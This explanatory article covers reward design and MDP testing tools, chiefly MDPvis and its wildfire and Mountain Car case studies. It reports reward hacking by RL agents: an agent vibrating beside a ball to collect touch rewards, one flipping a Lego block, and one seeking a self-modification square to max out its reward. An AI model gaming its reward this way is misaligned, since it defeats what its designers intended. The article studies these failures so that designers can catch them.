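# Interactive visual tools for designing rewards and policies in reinforcement learning

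## Rewards, policies and why a designer needs to see what a reward produces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards, without being told which action is right. A designer writes a rule that assigns rewards to events, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the largest total reward over the long run. Researchers have applied the method to walking robots, video games, HIV drug schedules and decisions about which wildfires to fight.

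An algorithm that maximises a reward will exploit any gap between that reward and what the designer had in mind, and such gaps are hard to spot by reading a formula. Interactive visual tools for reward design let a person change the reward, the simulated world or the agent's behaviour. The computer then works out what follows from the change and shows the person the result.

### States, actions and rewards

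The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions that follow one another in time. McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, in *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*, write it as a list of six things, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ, P0⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This is the dynamics of the problem, and in practice it is usually a simulator.
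- R(s, a), the reward function, gives a number for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later.
- P0 is the distribution of starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. One simulated run of a policy is a rollout, or trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. The dynamics are random, so the same policy can produce different returns on different rollouts. Policies are therefore ranked by expected return, which a designer can estimate by averaging over many rollouts. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, but it need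 not be good in any other sense. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a perfect optimiser is limited by the quality of the measure it optimises.

Few real tasks come with one obvious measure. Knox and colleagues list what matters in a car journey: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the comfort of the passengers, and effects on everybody outside the car. The designer has to put a number on each and then squeeze them all into a single number. The common way is a weighted sum,

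r = w1r1 + w2r2 + … + wdrd,

where each r is a reward component and each w is its reward weight.

Rewards for football robots are examples of such sums. The ball-control reward in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) has three components: a foot close to the ball, the ball moving at the commanded velocity, and the ball staying near the ground. Their weights are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Each component lies between 0 and 1, so the weights roughly indicate how much each one can contribute. The reward in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is harder to interpret. Scoring has a weight of 1000 and moving toward the ball a weight of 0.05, but goals are rare and the robot can move toward the ball at every step. How much each component contributes depends on how often the robot collects it, which depends on the policy,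 and the policy isn't known until training ends.

Designers also patch these formulas against tricks, but only the ones they foresee. The ball-control reward gives nothing for velocity when the ball rolls the wrong way. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) caps the reward for ball speed toward the goal at 6.0, so that the robot cannot exploit it with excessively hard shots.

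### The agent that vibrated beside the ball

McGregor and colleagues retell a story from Andrew Ng's 2003 doctoral thesis. A football-playing agent received a reward whenever it touched the ball, on the theory that a team with more possession scores more goals. The agent stood next to the ball and vibrated instead of advancing up the field, because vibrating produced the most touches.

The touching reward was a proxy reward, meaning the one someone wrote down rather than the one they intended. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy but badly on the intended reward. A reward is misspecified if its optimal policy is not what the designer or the people affected want. The football agent is one of many cases. DeepMind (2020) had collected around 60 examples of agents that earned reward without doing the task. In one, the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and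 the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by turning the red block upside down, which is easier than lifting it.

It's tempting to file the vibrating agent under "bad reward" and move on. McGregor and colleagues don't, and their reason matters for everything a visual tool has to do. They give four diagnoses of the same symptom:

- **Specification.** The designer should not have rewarded touches.
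- **Implementation.** The reward might be tolerable, but the simulator has a flaw: no player should be able to vibrate next to a ball.
- **Integration.** The reward and the simulator each look reasonable alone, yet together they pay out for touches far too often.
- **Optimisation.** Playing proper football might earn more even under this reward, and the learning algorithm failed to find it because vibrating is easier to discover.

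A designer might fix a shaking agent by rewriting the reward, correcting the physics, changing how often the simulator counts a touch, or changing only the optimiser to a better one. These repairs are unrelated, and watching the agent shake doesn't show the designer which one to make.

### Touch the ball or go for goal

The following version of the problem is small enough to solve by hand. An agent stands next to a ball, and the designer wants the agent to reach the goal. The agent can touch the ball, which gives a reward of b and leaves the state unchanged, or set off for the goal, which takes two moves. The first move gives no reward, and the second gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Once the agent sets off, it cannot go back to the ball. The discount factor is 0.9.

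Touching forever is worth b + 0.9b + 0.81b + …, which adds up to b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b. Going for goal is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The two are equal at b = 0.9.

An agent that touches the ball k times and then leaves earns 10b × (1 − 0.9^k) + 9 × 0.9^k. This is a weighted average of 10b and 9, so it can never exceed the larger of them. As the designer raises the bonus b from 0.89 to 0.91, the optimal agent therefore switches abruptly from walking straight to the goal to a policy that keeps touching the ball and never scores.

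Suppose the designer settles on b = 0.88, sees the agent score, and is satisfied. Now make the floor slippery, so that each move fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the agent where it was. Write V1 for the value of standing one move from the goal. With probability 0.8 the agent collects 10; with probability 0.2 it loses a step and tries again:

V1 = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V1, so V1 = 8/0.82 ≈ 9.76.

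The value V0 of setting off from the ball follows in the same way:

V0 = 0.8 × 0.9 × V1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V0, so V0 ≈ 7.02/0.82 ≈ 8.57.

Touching the ball needs no moves, so it is still worth 8.8, which is now more than scoring is worth. The optimal policy therefore changes from scoring to standing by the ball, even though the reward function is the same.

| Touch bonus b | Chance that a move fails | Touching forever | Going for goal | Optimal policy |
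|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0 | 8.8 | 9.00 | Go for goal |
| 0.95 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.00 | Touch forever |
| 0.88 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 8.57 | Touch forever |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.57 | Go for goal |

With b = 0.88, a failure rate of only about one move in ten is enough to cause the switch. Changing the discount factor can also cause it. On a dry floor, the break-even bonus is 10γ(1 − γ), so an engineer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted lowers the break-even bonus from 0.9 to about 0.1. This makes the agent much more willing to touch the ball forever. Whether b = 0.88 is a good bonus therefore depends on the agent's environment and discount factor.

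A computer reaches these values by repeated approximation. The method is value iteration, and Gureckis Lab's *MDP Visualization Demo*, a web page on which users draw small MDPs and solve them, animates it. The value of a state is the value of its best action:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)].

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over everything that might happen next. The algorithm starts with a guess, commonly zero everywhere, and sweeps through the states repeatedly until the values settle.

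On the slippery floor with b = 0.88, which option leads depends on how many sweeps the algorithm has run. If it starts from zero and updates all states together, touching leads after one sweep, 0.88 to 0, because the 10 at the goal has not yet propagated back to the start. Going for goal leads from the second sweep to the sixth. Touching overtakes it at the seventh, 8.58 to 8.56, and stays ahead. A designer who stopped after five sweeps would see an agent that scores, and would conclude that the reward was fine. A weak optimiser can therefore hide a misspecified reward, and it can also produce a bad policy from a good reward. Gureckis Lab's demo runs five sweeps per click, so one click could well be too few in this example.

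All four of McGregor and colleagues' diagnoses can apply to this toy example, and each ends with the agent standing by the ball. The designer may have set b at 0.95, which is a failure of specification. The floor may be slippery only in the simulator, which is a failure of implementation. The designer may have written a harmless 0.25 while the simulator registers four contacts in every step and gives a reward of 1.0, which is a failure of integration. Finally, the floor may be dry and b may be 0.88, but the optimiser quit after one sweep.

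### Edit, re-optimise, simulate, view, compare

Designers need experiments to tell these cases apart. In each experiment, the designer edits something, computes a new optimal policy, simulates and views its rollouts, and compares them with the rollouts from before the edit. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes much the same loop for reward design in general, in which the designer proposes a reward, trains a policy, evaluates its behaviour, revises the reward, and repeats the process.

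If a designer lowers b from 0.88 to 0.80 in the slippery-floor example and keeps the old policy, the agent still touches the ball and only its score changes, from 8.8 to 8.0, so the reward looks worse. Re-optimisation, which computes a new policy after an edit, shows that the agent now heads for the goal and earns 8.57 on average. People might be tempted to skip this step because it is usually the slow one, but the designer needs it to see what the edit did.

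The simulation has to produce many rollouts, because watching one typical run of each policy can lead a designer to rank them wrongly. Under the new policy, about 64 runs in 100 reach the goal in two steps, about 26 need three, and the rest take longer. A run with no slips returns 9. At the old bonus of 0.88, nearly two thirds of the runs toward the goal would therefore have returned more than the 8.8 from touching, but touching was still optimal because the slow runs lowered the average below 8.8.

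Comparing the policies that different rewards produce also shows how close a reward is to the point where the policy changes. McGregor and colleagues warn against relying on a policy that changes when the reward changes slightly. On this floor, b = 0.80 and b = 0.85 produce exactly the same behaviour, although 0.85 is much closer to the break-even of 0.857. A designer can't see this difference from the final policy alone, but can find it by also trying b = 0.86, where the behaviour changes.

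In the toy example, a few lines of algebra can replace all this. Real problems have dozens of state variables, several weights and no formula for the break-even point, and a single setting can yield hundreds of rollouts, each many steps long. Visual analytics is suited to problems like these. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) defines it as the combination of automated analysis with interactive visualisation to help people understand, reason and make decisions from very large and complex data. In reward design, the optimiser and simulator do the automated analysis, and the visualisation lets a person notice behaviour such as the agent standing by the ball.

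To notice when a policy is behaving wrongly, a designer needs to know how it should behave. McGregor and colleagues treat testing as comparing what a program does with what somebody expected it to do, and a tool can show only what the program does. For example, a forester knows that a large fire shouldn't stop abruptly along a straight line, but a programmer looking at the same picture may see nothing odd. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one particular agent behaves well may also end up with a reward that works only for that agent.

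People worked this way long before they had general tools for it. McGregor and colleagues interviewed MDP researchers and found that they relied on home-made testing programs and informed trial and error. A researcher would typically write a small program for stepping through the simulator by hand, and then a display of how the state develops under a policy. McGregor and colleagues built MDPvis because none of the researchers had a general tool they used for this.

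## MDPvis: editing rewards, dynamics and policies in one interface

MDPvis grew out of a forestry problem. When lightning starts a fire in a US National Forest, the manager must either fight it or let it burn. Fighting it costs money immediately. Letting it burn may destroy harvestable timber but also removes fuel for later fires, so one decision can affect the forest for decades. MDPvis is a public web page that connects to a simulator of this problem, in which harvesting timber increases the reward and fighting fires reduces it.

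McGregor and colleagues first designed displays for this forest, then generalised them to work with any MDP whose simulator can respond to a few web requests. They designed the tool for subject experts willing to learn what an MDP is, programmers who write simulators, and researchers who work on optimisers. They excluded people affected by the policy, such as local homeowners, because designing for them would have limited what the tool could offer the other users.

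### The controls

The top of the MDPvis page has four panels. The reward panel is a list of numbers in editable boxes. In the football example above, the touch bonus b and the reward of 10 for reaching the goal would each have a box. To see the effect of changing a reward, the user has to press one button to compute a new policy and another to simulate new rollouts.

The model panel controls how the simulator's dynamics behave, which states a run can start from, how many steps it lasts and how many runs to simulate. It can also include switches that turn off parts of the simulator or trade accuracy for speed. The optimiser's settings, such as its learning rate and stopping tolerance, are in the same panel. A designer who suspects the optimiser stops too early, as it did after five sweeps on the slippery floor, can raise the limit on sweeps and see whether the behaviour changes.

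The policy panel shows the policy as a set of numbers that the user can edit by hand. This works when the policy has a few coefficients with clear meanings. The wildfire policy resembles a logistic regression, in which the probability of an action is 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z is a weighted sum of the state variables. The setup guide for MDPvis gives an example with a constant of 10, a coefficient of 3 on one measure of fuel and −1 on another. If the action is suppression, a forester can tell from the coefficients that the policy is more likely to suppress a fire when the first measure is higher and less likely when the second is higher.

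The fourth panel is a history of rollout sets, each stored with the parameters that produced it. The user can restore an old set or compare it with the current one. The history does not record the version of the simulator's code, so if a programmer fixes a bug between two sets, comparing them mixes the effects of the fix and the user's edit. McGregor and colleagues suggest treating each build of the code as another parameter that the user can select.

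### Four requests to the simulator

MDPvis itself contains no forest and no optimiser. It sends four kinds of request to a small web server that sits in front of the user's own code:

- *Initialize* fetches the parameters. For each one the server returns a name, a description, the current value, and a minimum and maximum, and MDPvis turns these into boxes.
- *Rollouts* sends the values in the boxes and receives simulated runs. Each run is a list of states, and each state is a list of named numbers, such as burn time and timber harvested.
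- *Optimize* sends the same values and receives a new policy.
- *State* fetches the full details of a run that the user has selected, including pictures.

Connecting the wildfire simulator took one line of code to convert its output, plus some edits to a template file. McGregor and colleagues found it harder to turn the incoming values into the data types the simulator expected, and to write the loop that runs the simulator many times.

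*Optimize* and *state* are optional in the setup guide. This makes it easy to get started, but without *optimize* the user can't re-optimise after changing a reward.

### From hundreds of runs to one picture

Three displays appear below the panels. Histograms show how each state variable varies across the rollouts at one time step. Fan charts show how a variable changes over the whole rollout. At each time step, MDPvis sorts the rollouts by the variable's value and finds the deciles, which divide the sorted list into tenths. It draws a pale area from the smallest value to the largest, then progressively darker bands toward the median. With 200 rollouts, about 20 fall between each pair of neighbouring deciles. A narrow fan means that the rollouts have similar values, while a wide pale edge means that a few have unusual ones.

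The user can drag across a range in a histogram or a fan chart to keep only the rollouts inside it, and all the other charts redraw to match. The charts then show P(S | Sn ∈ F), the distribution of states given that the state at step n fell in the chosen range F. When only a few rollouts are left, MDPvis replaces the bands with one line per rollout. Clicking on a line opens the third display, a row of images or videos of that rollout's states. McGregor and colleagues considered several standard plots for data with many variables but found them all inadequate for showing a single rollout, so they used images from the simulator instead. The foresters were already drawing maps of timber and fuel, so MDPvis displays those.

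Comparison mode subtracts one set of rollouts from another. Histograms become bar charts of the difference in counts. In a fan chart, MDPvis subtracts the edges of each coloured band from the edges of the matching band in the other set. If the two sets have the same distribution at every time step, the fan chart becomes a flat line at zero.

A flat line doesn't prove that two sets of runs behave alike, because MDPvis compares the distributions one time step at a time. Suppose that under one policy the same half of the runs burn heavily every year, while under another a random half burn heavily each year. The difference is zero throughout, because half the runs burn heavily each year under both policies. The user can tell the policies apart by filtering for the runs that burned heavily in the first year. In the second year, all of these runs burn heavily under the first policy, but only about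 half do under the second.

### Twenty-six questions to ask of an MDP

Users can't tell from a page of linked charts where to look, so McGregor and colleagues listed 26 testing questions, based on their own work on wildfire and on interviews with researchers outside the project. They grouped the questions under six tasks that Sedlmair and colleagues had proposed in 2014 for exploring any simulation by varying its inputs. *MDPVIS* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2015) phrases each task as a plain question, and the table below pairs a paraphrase of that question with one example from the list.

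| Task | What the tester wants to know | Questions | An example, and how to answer it in MDPvis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Do the outputs match real data or expectations? | 5 | Do the rewards reflect what stakeholders prefer? Filter down to single rollouts and examine their rewards. |
| Outliers | Do improbable events happen more often than they should? | 3 | Are the most extreme changes of state realistic? Filter down to them. |
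| Partition | Do different parameters produce the differences one expects? | 6 | Does a policy with a better average carry a higher risk of catastrophe? Compare its rollouts with those of the alternative. |
| Optimisation | Did the optimiser find a local optimum, and is the policy exploiting a bug? | 4 | Can a person beat the optimised policy? Edit the policy's numbers and simulate again. |
| Uncertainty | How much confidence do the results deserve? | 2 | How certain is the policy about a choice? Filter the state variables and watch the mix of actions shift. |
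| Sensitivity | Do small changes to the system cause big changes in the policy? | 6 | Do different policies earn their reward from different components? Compare their rollouts. |

In the optimisation row, a local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy might be better. To check for a local optimum, the user starts the optimiser from a completely different policy and sees which policy it reaches.

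An earlier, shorter version of the list, with 24 questions, appeared in *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization*. There, McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues advised anyone checking a reward against stakeholders' preferences to look at the parameters of the reward function. The later advice is to look at the rewards that individual rollouts earn. This is an improvement, because a stakeholder who can't judge whether a coefficient should be 0.3 or 0.5 may well be able to judge whether a particular forest deserved a high score.

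Question 7, whether the policy inappropriately exploits modelling choices, is the closest to reward hacking. McGregor and colleagues give a procedure for nearly every other question, but for this one they write only that detecting such an unforeseen problem "requires exploration". MDPvis makes that exploration quicker, but it has no test for the ball-touching agent that a designer could run without already suspecting a problem.

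### Testing a reward against an expectation

A designer who has a suspicion or a firm belief about how the system should respond can test it with an experiment. McGregor and colleagues compare this to unit testing, where a programmer writes down the right answer for a small piece of code and the computer checks whether the code produces it. A forester can often recognise an unhealthy forest in a chart, even if they can't define a healthy one in code.

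The main example for rewards uses an invented forest whose trees are worth nothing at harvest. Firefighting costs money and saves nothing of value, so the best policy should never suppress a fire. The user then changes the reward so that timber is worth billions of dollars and presses the optimise button. The new policy should start suppressing fires, and if it doesn't change, there is probably a bug.

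The test doesn't locate the bug. The box on the screen may not be connected to the simulator, the optimiser may be stuck, or the simulated harvest may not depend on fires. The test can also pass when a reward component has the wrong weight. In the football example, a touch bonus of a million makes the agent touch the ball forever and a bonus of zero makes it score, as expected, but neither result shows that a bonus of 0.88 is too high on a slippery floor. Extreme values show whether a reward component influences the policy. To find out whether its weight is right, a designer has to try values close to the one in use.

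Other expectations are about the simulated world. If one policy lets every fire burn and another suppresses them all, more land should burn under the first in the early years and less later, as the fires use up the fuel. In comparison mode, the chart should start above zero and then fall, so a chart that keeps rising suggests a bug.

Users can check the simulator against historical records in a similar way, by replacing each simulated value of a variable such as tree growth with its percentile in the historical data. If the simulator is realistic, 10% of the simulated values should fall below the historical 10th percentile in every year, 20% below the 20th, and so on. The fan chart's bands should then be level and evenly spaced, and a drift in any band shows when the simulated forest departs from the real one.

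### What the foresters found

The main evidence for MDPvis is a case study in which forestry economists tested their own wildfire simulator, which combined models of fire spread, plant growth, weather, firefighting and timber harvests. They found bugs related to most of the questions on the list.

In the easiest example to picture, a fire stopped along a straight line. The foresters filtered 200 rollouts of 60 years each down to the ones with the most extreme fires, opened the maps, and saw that the fires were not spreading east or south from where they started. Nobody could have seen this on small fires, because the simulator also cuts timber in rectangles, which hid the odd shapes.

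The weather bug was harder to see. The foresters compared a policy that suppresses every fire with one that lets every fire burn, using the same random seed for both. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers the simulator draws, so both policies should have faced the same weather and ignition dates. The chart of actions correctly showed the two policies differing at every fire. The chart of ignition dates should have been flat, but it showed slight differences.

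The number of random numbers the simulator used depended on the action. If suppressing a fire uses one extra random number, every later draw shifts by one place and the rest of the run gets different weather. A forest manager could then, in effect, choose the weather by trying policies until one produced a good year. Without a shared seed, small differences like these would be ordinary sampling noise and not worth investigating.

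The optimiser's policies beat the simple baselines, but the foresters could easily improve them by editing the coefficients by hand, which shouldn't be possible at a local optimum. When the foresters asked for longer rollouts, the program crashed with a division by zero in its importance sampling, which reweights runs from one policy to estimate the value of another. McGregor and colleagues suspect that this fault caused the poor policies.

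In the simulator, the extreme policy of letting all wildfires burn earned a higher expected reward than suppressing all of them. Yet foresters suppress the vast majority of wildfires in practice. In 2015, McGregor and colleagues left open whether the model balanced the rewards wrongly or real forestry was doing the opposite of what works best.

McGregor and colleagues later found the cause of this result by filtering for the largest fires. The simulator caps the harvest according to how fast the trees are growing. The forest regrows very quickly after a large fire, which raises both the cap and the harvest reward. In other cases the harvest hardly depended on the policy, because it fell substantially only when old trees that had stopped growing dominated the landscape, which rarely happened in the simulator. Suppressing fires therefore cost money and saved little or no timber.

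After using MDPvis with other simulators of US federal land, the team concluded that the trade-off was faithful to the real one, although it looks like an error caused by combining a reward and a simulator that each seem reasonable alone. The display had helped them find the cause of the surprising behaviour, but they needed outside knowledge to decide whether it was a mistake. Because the best policy was always to let the fire burn, there was little point in optimising it, so they proposed switching to privately managed forests or studying policies under different harvest levels.

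The harvest rule also complicates the test with billion-dollar timber. Because the harvest in this forest barely depends on firefighting, and big fires can even increase it, a higher timber price gives an optimiser little reason to suppress fires. Even a perfect optimiser would probably have failed the test, because the expectation behind it was wrong for this forest. A failed test can mean a bug in the system or a mistake in the tester's understanding, and the chart looks the same in both cases.

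### A missing spread in Mountain Car

McGregor and colleagues also connected MDPvis to RLPy, a public collection of 26 reinforcement learning problems, and found a bug in Mountain Car, one of the best-known problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to get out. A noise parameter sets the probability that the simulator replaces the chosen action with a random one. With the noise at 0.2, the car's position should have varied from run to run, but the fan chart showed a single line.

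The setting had no effect because the code stored the new noise level under a name capitalised differently from the one that held the default. McGregor and colleagues sent a correction to RLPy's maintainers, who accepted it within a day. The original developers could easily miss this bug, because an animation of one car looks normal whether or not the next run would be identical.

A single line isn't always a bug, though. RLPy also includes a simulation of HIV treatment, in which the policy decides every five days which drugs to give. The simulated patient follows equations with no randomness. When McGregor and colleagues tried a policy that gives drugs at random times, the fan chart had some spread. When they tried one that gives drugs only if the virus count spikes, all the patients had the same history. This is correct, even though the chart has as little spread as the faulty one from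 Mountain Car.

The Mountain Car bug is probably the best evidence for the tool, because outsiders checked the correction and accepted it. The wildfire study is weaker evidence because the foresters were co-authors of the paper and had helped to shape the tool, and the doctoral student who programmed MDPvis worked alongside them during the sessions. Nobody gave a second group the same simulator with ordinary tools, so we can't know how many of the bugs the foresters would have found without MDPvis, or how long it would have taken them. McGregor and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. They describe the sessions as the foresters' first use of MDPvis, but the 2015 paper does not include the harvest explanation, so that diagnosis presumably took longer than a first session.

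The case study is decent evidence that MDPvis helps experts debug a simulator, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the tool helps people find misspecified rewards. Some of the bugs found would have ruined any policy computed from the simulator. The fire spread and weather bugs were in the simulator, and the division by zero was in the optimiser. The only finding about what the reward encourages turned out to reflect a feature of federal forestry.

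### Vismon, World Lines and PMC-VIS

Other tools had already let people explore the consequences of decisions in a simulated world, though with less freedom to change the problem. Booshehrian, Moëller and colleagues (2012) built *Vismon* for fishery managers who know a great deal about fish but are not experts in simulation or statistics. Before *Vismon*, the scientists who had built the models had to lead the analysis. According to McGregor and colleagues, a manager of an Alaskan fishery can filter 121 options, produced by varying two management parameters, but can't look at any option that the scientists have not computed in advance. Computing the options in advance makes the tool fast and suits a problem with two parameters, but with eleven settings for each parameter, five parameters would give about 161,000 combinations.

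*World Lines* (Waser, Fuchs and colleagues, 2010), by contrast, runs new simulations on request. Its users can explore alternative scenarios, such as different emergency responses to a flood. An action during a run creates a branch, and the user can follow several possible futures side by side. The user makes the decisions that a policy would make in an MDP. World Lines can therefore help someone find a good response to one flood, but it doesn't centre on policies that a machine has learned, so it isn't suited to showing how an optimiser would exploit a badly written reward.

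Korn, Méndez and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-VIS*, call MDPvis "quite abstract" for understanding a model, because it shows neither the model itself nor individual decisions. For example, a fan chart can show that most runs end badly without showing which choice led there. Their more recent tool, PMC-VIS, draws the MDP as a graph. Rectangles are states, small circles are actions, and lines connect each circle to the possible next states, with their probabilities. Solid lines mark the optimal policy's choices, and dashed lines mark inferior ones.

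PMC-VIS gets its numbers from probabilistic model checking rather than sampled rollouts. This method computes quantities such as the probability of success or the expected cost for every state the system can reach. PMC-VIS shows them on a parallel coordinates plot, which has one axis for each quantity and draws each state as a line across all the axes. In one example, Korn and colleagues model a group of servers. The model has 93,588 states, 84 of which are possible starting configurations. A user selects the configurations with the best chance of finishing all tasks, then narrows these to the ones that use the least energy, which leaves three.

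No screen could usefully show 93,588 states at once, so PMC-VIS starts with a few and lets the user expand the ones that look interesting. The user can then follow a chain of decisions exactly, but may never open the part of the graph where the policy behaves oddly. The method also requires listing every reachable state, which is feasible for the servers but not for a landscape of about a million pixels with 13 variables each, where sampling rollouts is the practical option.

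Korn and colleagues illustrate PMC-VIS with usage scenarios and speed measurements but report no user study. The tool is still under development, and TU Dresden's *pmc-vis* page now shows, alongside the graph, an editor that annotates the model's code according to the states the user has selected. With MDPvis, a forester who finds a bug has to describe it to a programmer, and an editor like this could help with that step.

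### Neural policies and slow simulators

The MDPvis approach has two limitations. The first is that its policy panel doesn't suit neural networks. A forester can edit the coefficient on fuel, but a network may have millions of weights, none of which means anything to a person on its own. The setup guide for MDPvis suggests representing a network by a version number. The user can then compare version 5 with version 4, or ask for more training, but can't adjust the policy by hand to see whether a person could do better, which is the test that exposed the faulty wildfire optimiser.

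The other displays still work because they need only rollouts. McGregor and colleagues connected MDPvis to 55 Atari games, where the state is a screen image with no variables like fuel or timber to plot. For Ms. Pac-Man, they plotted how closely each later frame matched a reference frame, pixel by pixel. The chart shows when the game returns to its opening position after a ghost catches the player. However, similarity between pixels may have nothing to do with the features a trained network uses to choose its actions.

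The second limit is time. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, wrote that MDPvis lets users change rewards and view the resulting behaviour, but doesn't provide the automatic optimisation that stakeholders would need to explore rewards on their own. The optimise button in MDPvis only passes the request on, so somebody still has to supply an optimiser that can handle the problem at a speed people will tolerate. Their detailed wildfire simulator can take up to seven hours to simulate a single 100-year rollout. At that rate, 200 rollouts run one after another would take 1,400 hours, or about 58 days, and an optimiser has to evaluate many policies before it can return one.

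## Recomputing the best policy after each edit

When a user edits a reward in MDPvis, the charts of fuel and timber remain correct for the old policy because the reward does not affect how the forest changes. But McGregor and colleagues point out that the figures for expected value and optimality are out of date until the user re-optimises the policy.

A tool could skip the optimiser and simply rescore the old rollouts, which takes almost no time. Write F1 for the expected discounted total of the first reward component under some policy, F2 for the second, and so on. The policy's value is then

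V = w1F1 + w2F2 + … + wdFd,

and a new weight changes V immediately, without any simulation. But the totals F1, F2, … still describe the old behaviour. The best policy for the new reward does at least as well as the rescored value, and rescoring shows neither how much better it does nor what it does differently.

In the football example, each policy's value plots as a straight line against the touch bonus b. On the slippery floor, touching the ball forever has value 10b, while going for goal has value 8.57 whatever the bonus. Rescoring updates the value of one policy as b changes, whereas re-optimisation finds the policy with the higher value at the new b. A designer mostly wants to know where the lines cross, because the best policy changes there.

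In their 2017 work on wildfire policies, McGregor and colleagues set the demanding standard that users should be able to re-optimise at interactive speed and without a machine learning researcher's help. How a tool can get near that standard depends mainly on the size of the model and the speed of the simulator.

### Exact sweeps for small models

If a program has a list of every state and every transition probability, it can use value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps through the states and recalculates each one's value from the values of the previous sweep. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. Reducing that error to a tenth takes at most 22 sweeps with γ = 0.9 but can take 230 with γ = 0.99, so making an agent more far-sighted also makes each edit slower to evaluate.

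Starting from the old values instead of from zero after a small edit often saves sweeps, but it can briefly give the wrong answer. On the slippery floor with b = 0.88, for example, the agent touches the ball forever, and standing by the ball is worth 8.8. The designer then lowers b to 0.80, which makes going for goal the better choice. The first sweep still gives 8.72 for touching and 8.61 for going, because both calculations use the old 8.8. Touching stays ahead for three sweeps and falls behind in the fourth. Starting from zero would have put going for goal ahead from the second sweep.

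A designer who looks too early would conclude that the edit had no effect. The program can guard against this by bounding the remaining error. If the largest change in the last sweep was δ, every value is within δγ/(1 − γ) of the correct one. After the first sweep in the example, δ is 0.08 and the possible error is 0.72, far more than the gap between the two actions' values.

Gureckis Lab's browser demo shows these calculations. A user selects a state, presses the arrow keys to raise or lower its reward by 1, and clicks to run five more sweeps. Dots travel from each action to its possible next states and return with their values, and a green highlight marks the best action. The user can also display the Q-value beside each action, which is probably the most useful option for designing a reward. With b = 0.80 on the slippery floor, touching once and then acting optimally is worth 8.51, compared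 with 8.57 for setting off. With b = 0.85, the values are 8.560 and 8.566. The highlighted policy is the same in both cases, but the second is nearly a tie.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) provides browser demos of agents that have to learn what kind of world they are in while they act. Users set parameters of the agent and its environment, run the simulation and replay interesting moments. These agents plan by sampling possible futures instead of sweeping through every state. On a 10-by-10 grid where one square dispenses rewards, an agent that samples very few futures never finds that square.

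Another demo shows how much the planner matters. An agent that looks six steps ahead searches for the dispenser normally until a "self-modification" square comes within range, then heads straight for it. Once it arrives, everything it perceives carries the maximum reward, and it stops doing anything useful. The flaw was in the environment from the start, but a designer using a shorter planning horizon might never have seen it.

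Exact sweeps are infeasible for the wildfire problem. Even if each of the roughly one million pixels could only be burnt or unburnt, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible landscapes, a number with about 300,000 digits.

### Stitching stored fires into new runs

A surrogate model replaces a slow simulator with a fast approximation. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo*, considered writing a faster wildfire simulator, but it would have needed validation. They also considered fitting equations to the slow simulator's output, but that would have been a major modelling project. They reused old simulations instead.

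Their starting point was Model-Free Monte Carlo (MFMC), a method by Raphael Fonteneau and colleagues. It needs a database of steps from earlier runs, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. To produce a run for a new policy, the program does the following:

1. It takes the current state and looks up the action the policy selects there.
2. It finds the stored step whose state and action are most similar.
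3. It adopts that step's reward and next state.
4. It removes the step from the database and repeats the process from the new state.

Suppose a forest has 300,000 high-fuel pixels and the policy suppresses the fire. The nearest stored step might be a suppressed fire in a forest with 290,000 such pixels. The run then continues from the state that followed in that second forest. Removing used steps prevents one lucky year from appearing in several runs of the same set.

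MFMC works when a few numbers describe the state. If each variable has ten levels, covering every combination takes ten stored steps for one variable but 100 million for eight. Distances also become less informative with more variables, so the nearest stored step may not be a good match.

McGregor and colleagues reduced the number of variables by leaving out the weather and the place where lightning strikes. These are exogenous, meaning that neither the firefighting decision nor the condition of the forest influences them. The simulator also draws them afresh at each step. If x is the forest and e is the weather and ignition point, then

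P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = P(e′) × P(x′ | x, e, a).

The new method, MFMCi (the i stands for "independencies"), searches for a similar forest without comparing the weather. It then applies the policy to the weather stored with that forest. This is valid because the stored weather is a random draw from the same distribution as any other weather.

If the database contains only the actions that the old policy took, it can bias the simulation of a new policy. Suppose the old policy suppressed fires only in hot, dry weather, and the new one suppresses every fire. A program that rejects stored steps until it finds a suppressed fire will accept only hot, dry days. The simulated climate would get worse because of a firefighting decision, much like the random-number bug that the foresters found with MDPvis. McGregor and colleagues removed this bias by simulating both actions at every stored step, so that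 the program never has to reject one. Building the database this way requires more simulation.

The program compares forests by seven summary measures, such as canopy height and the number of high-fuel pixels. It also weights the year so heavily that a step from year 12 can only replace another step from year 12. Because the measures don't show where the fuel is, two forests with the same amount of fuel in different places can match perfectly, although a particular fire would spread differently in each.

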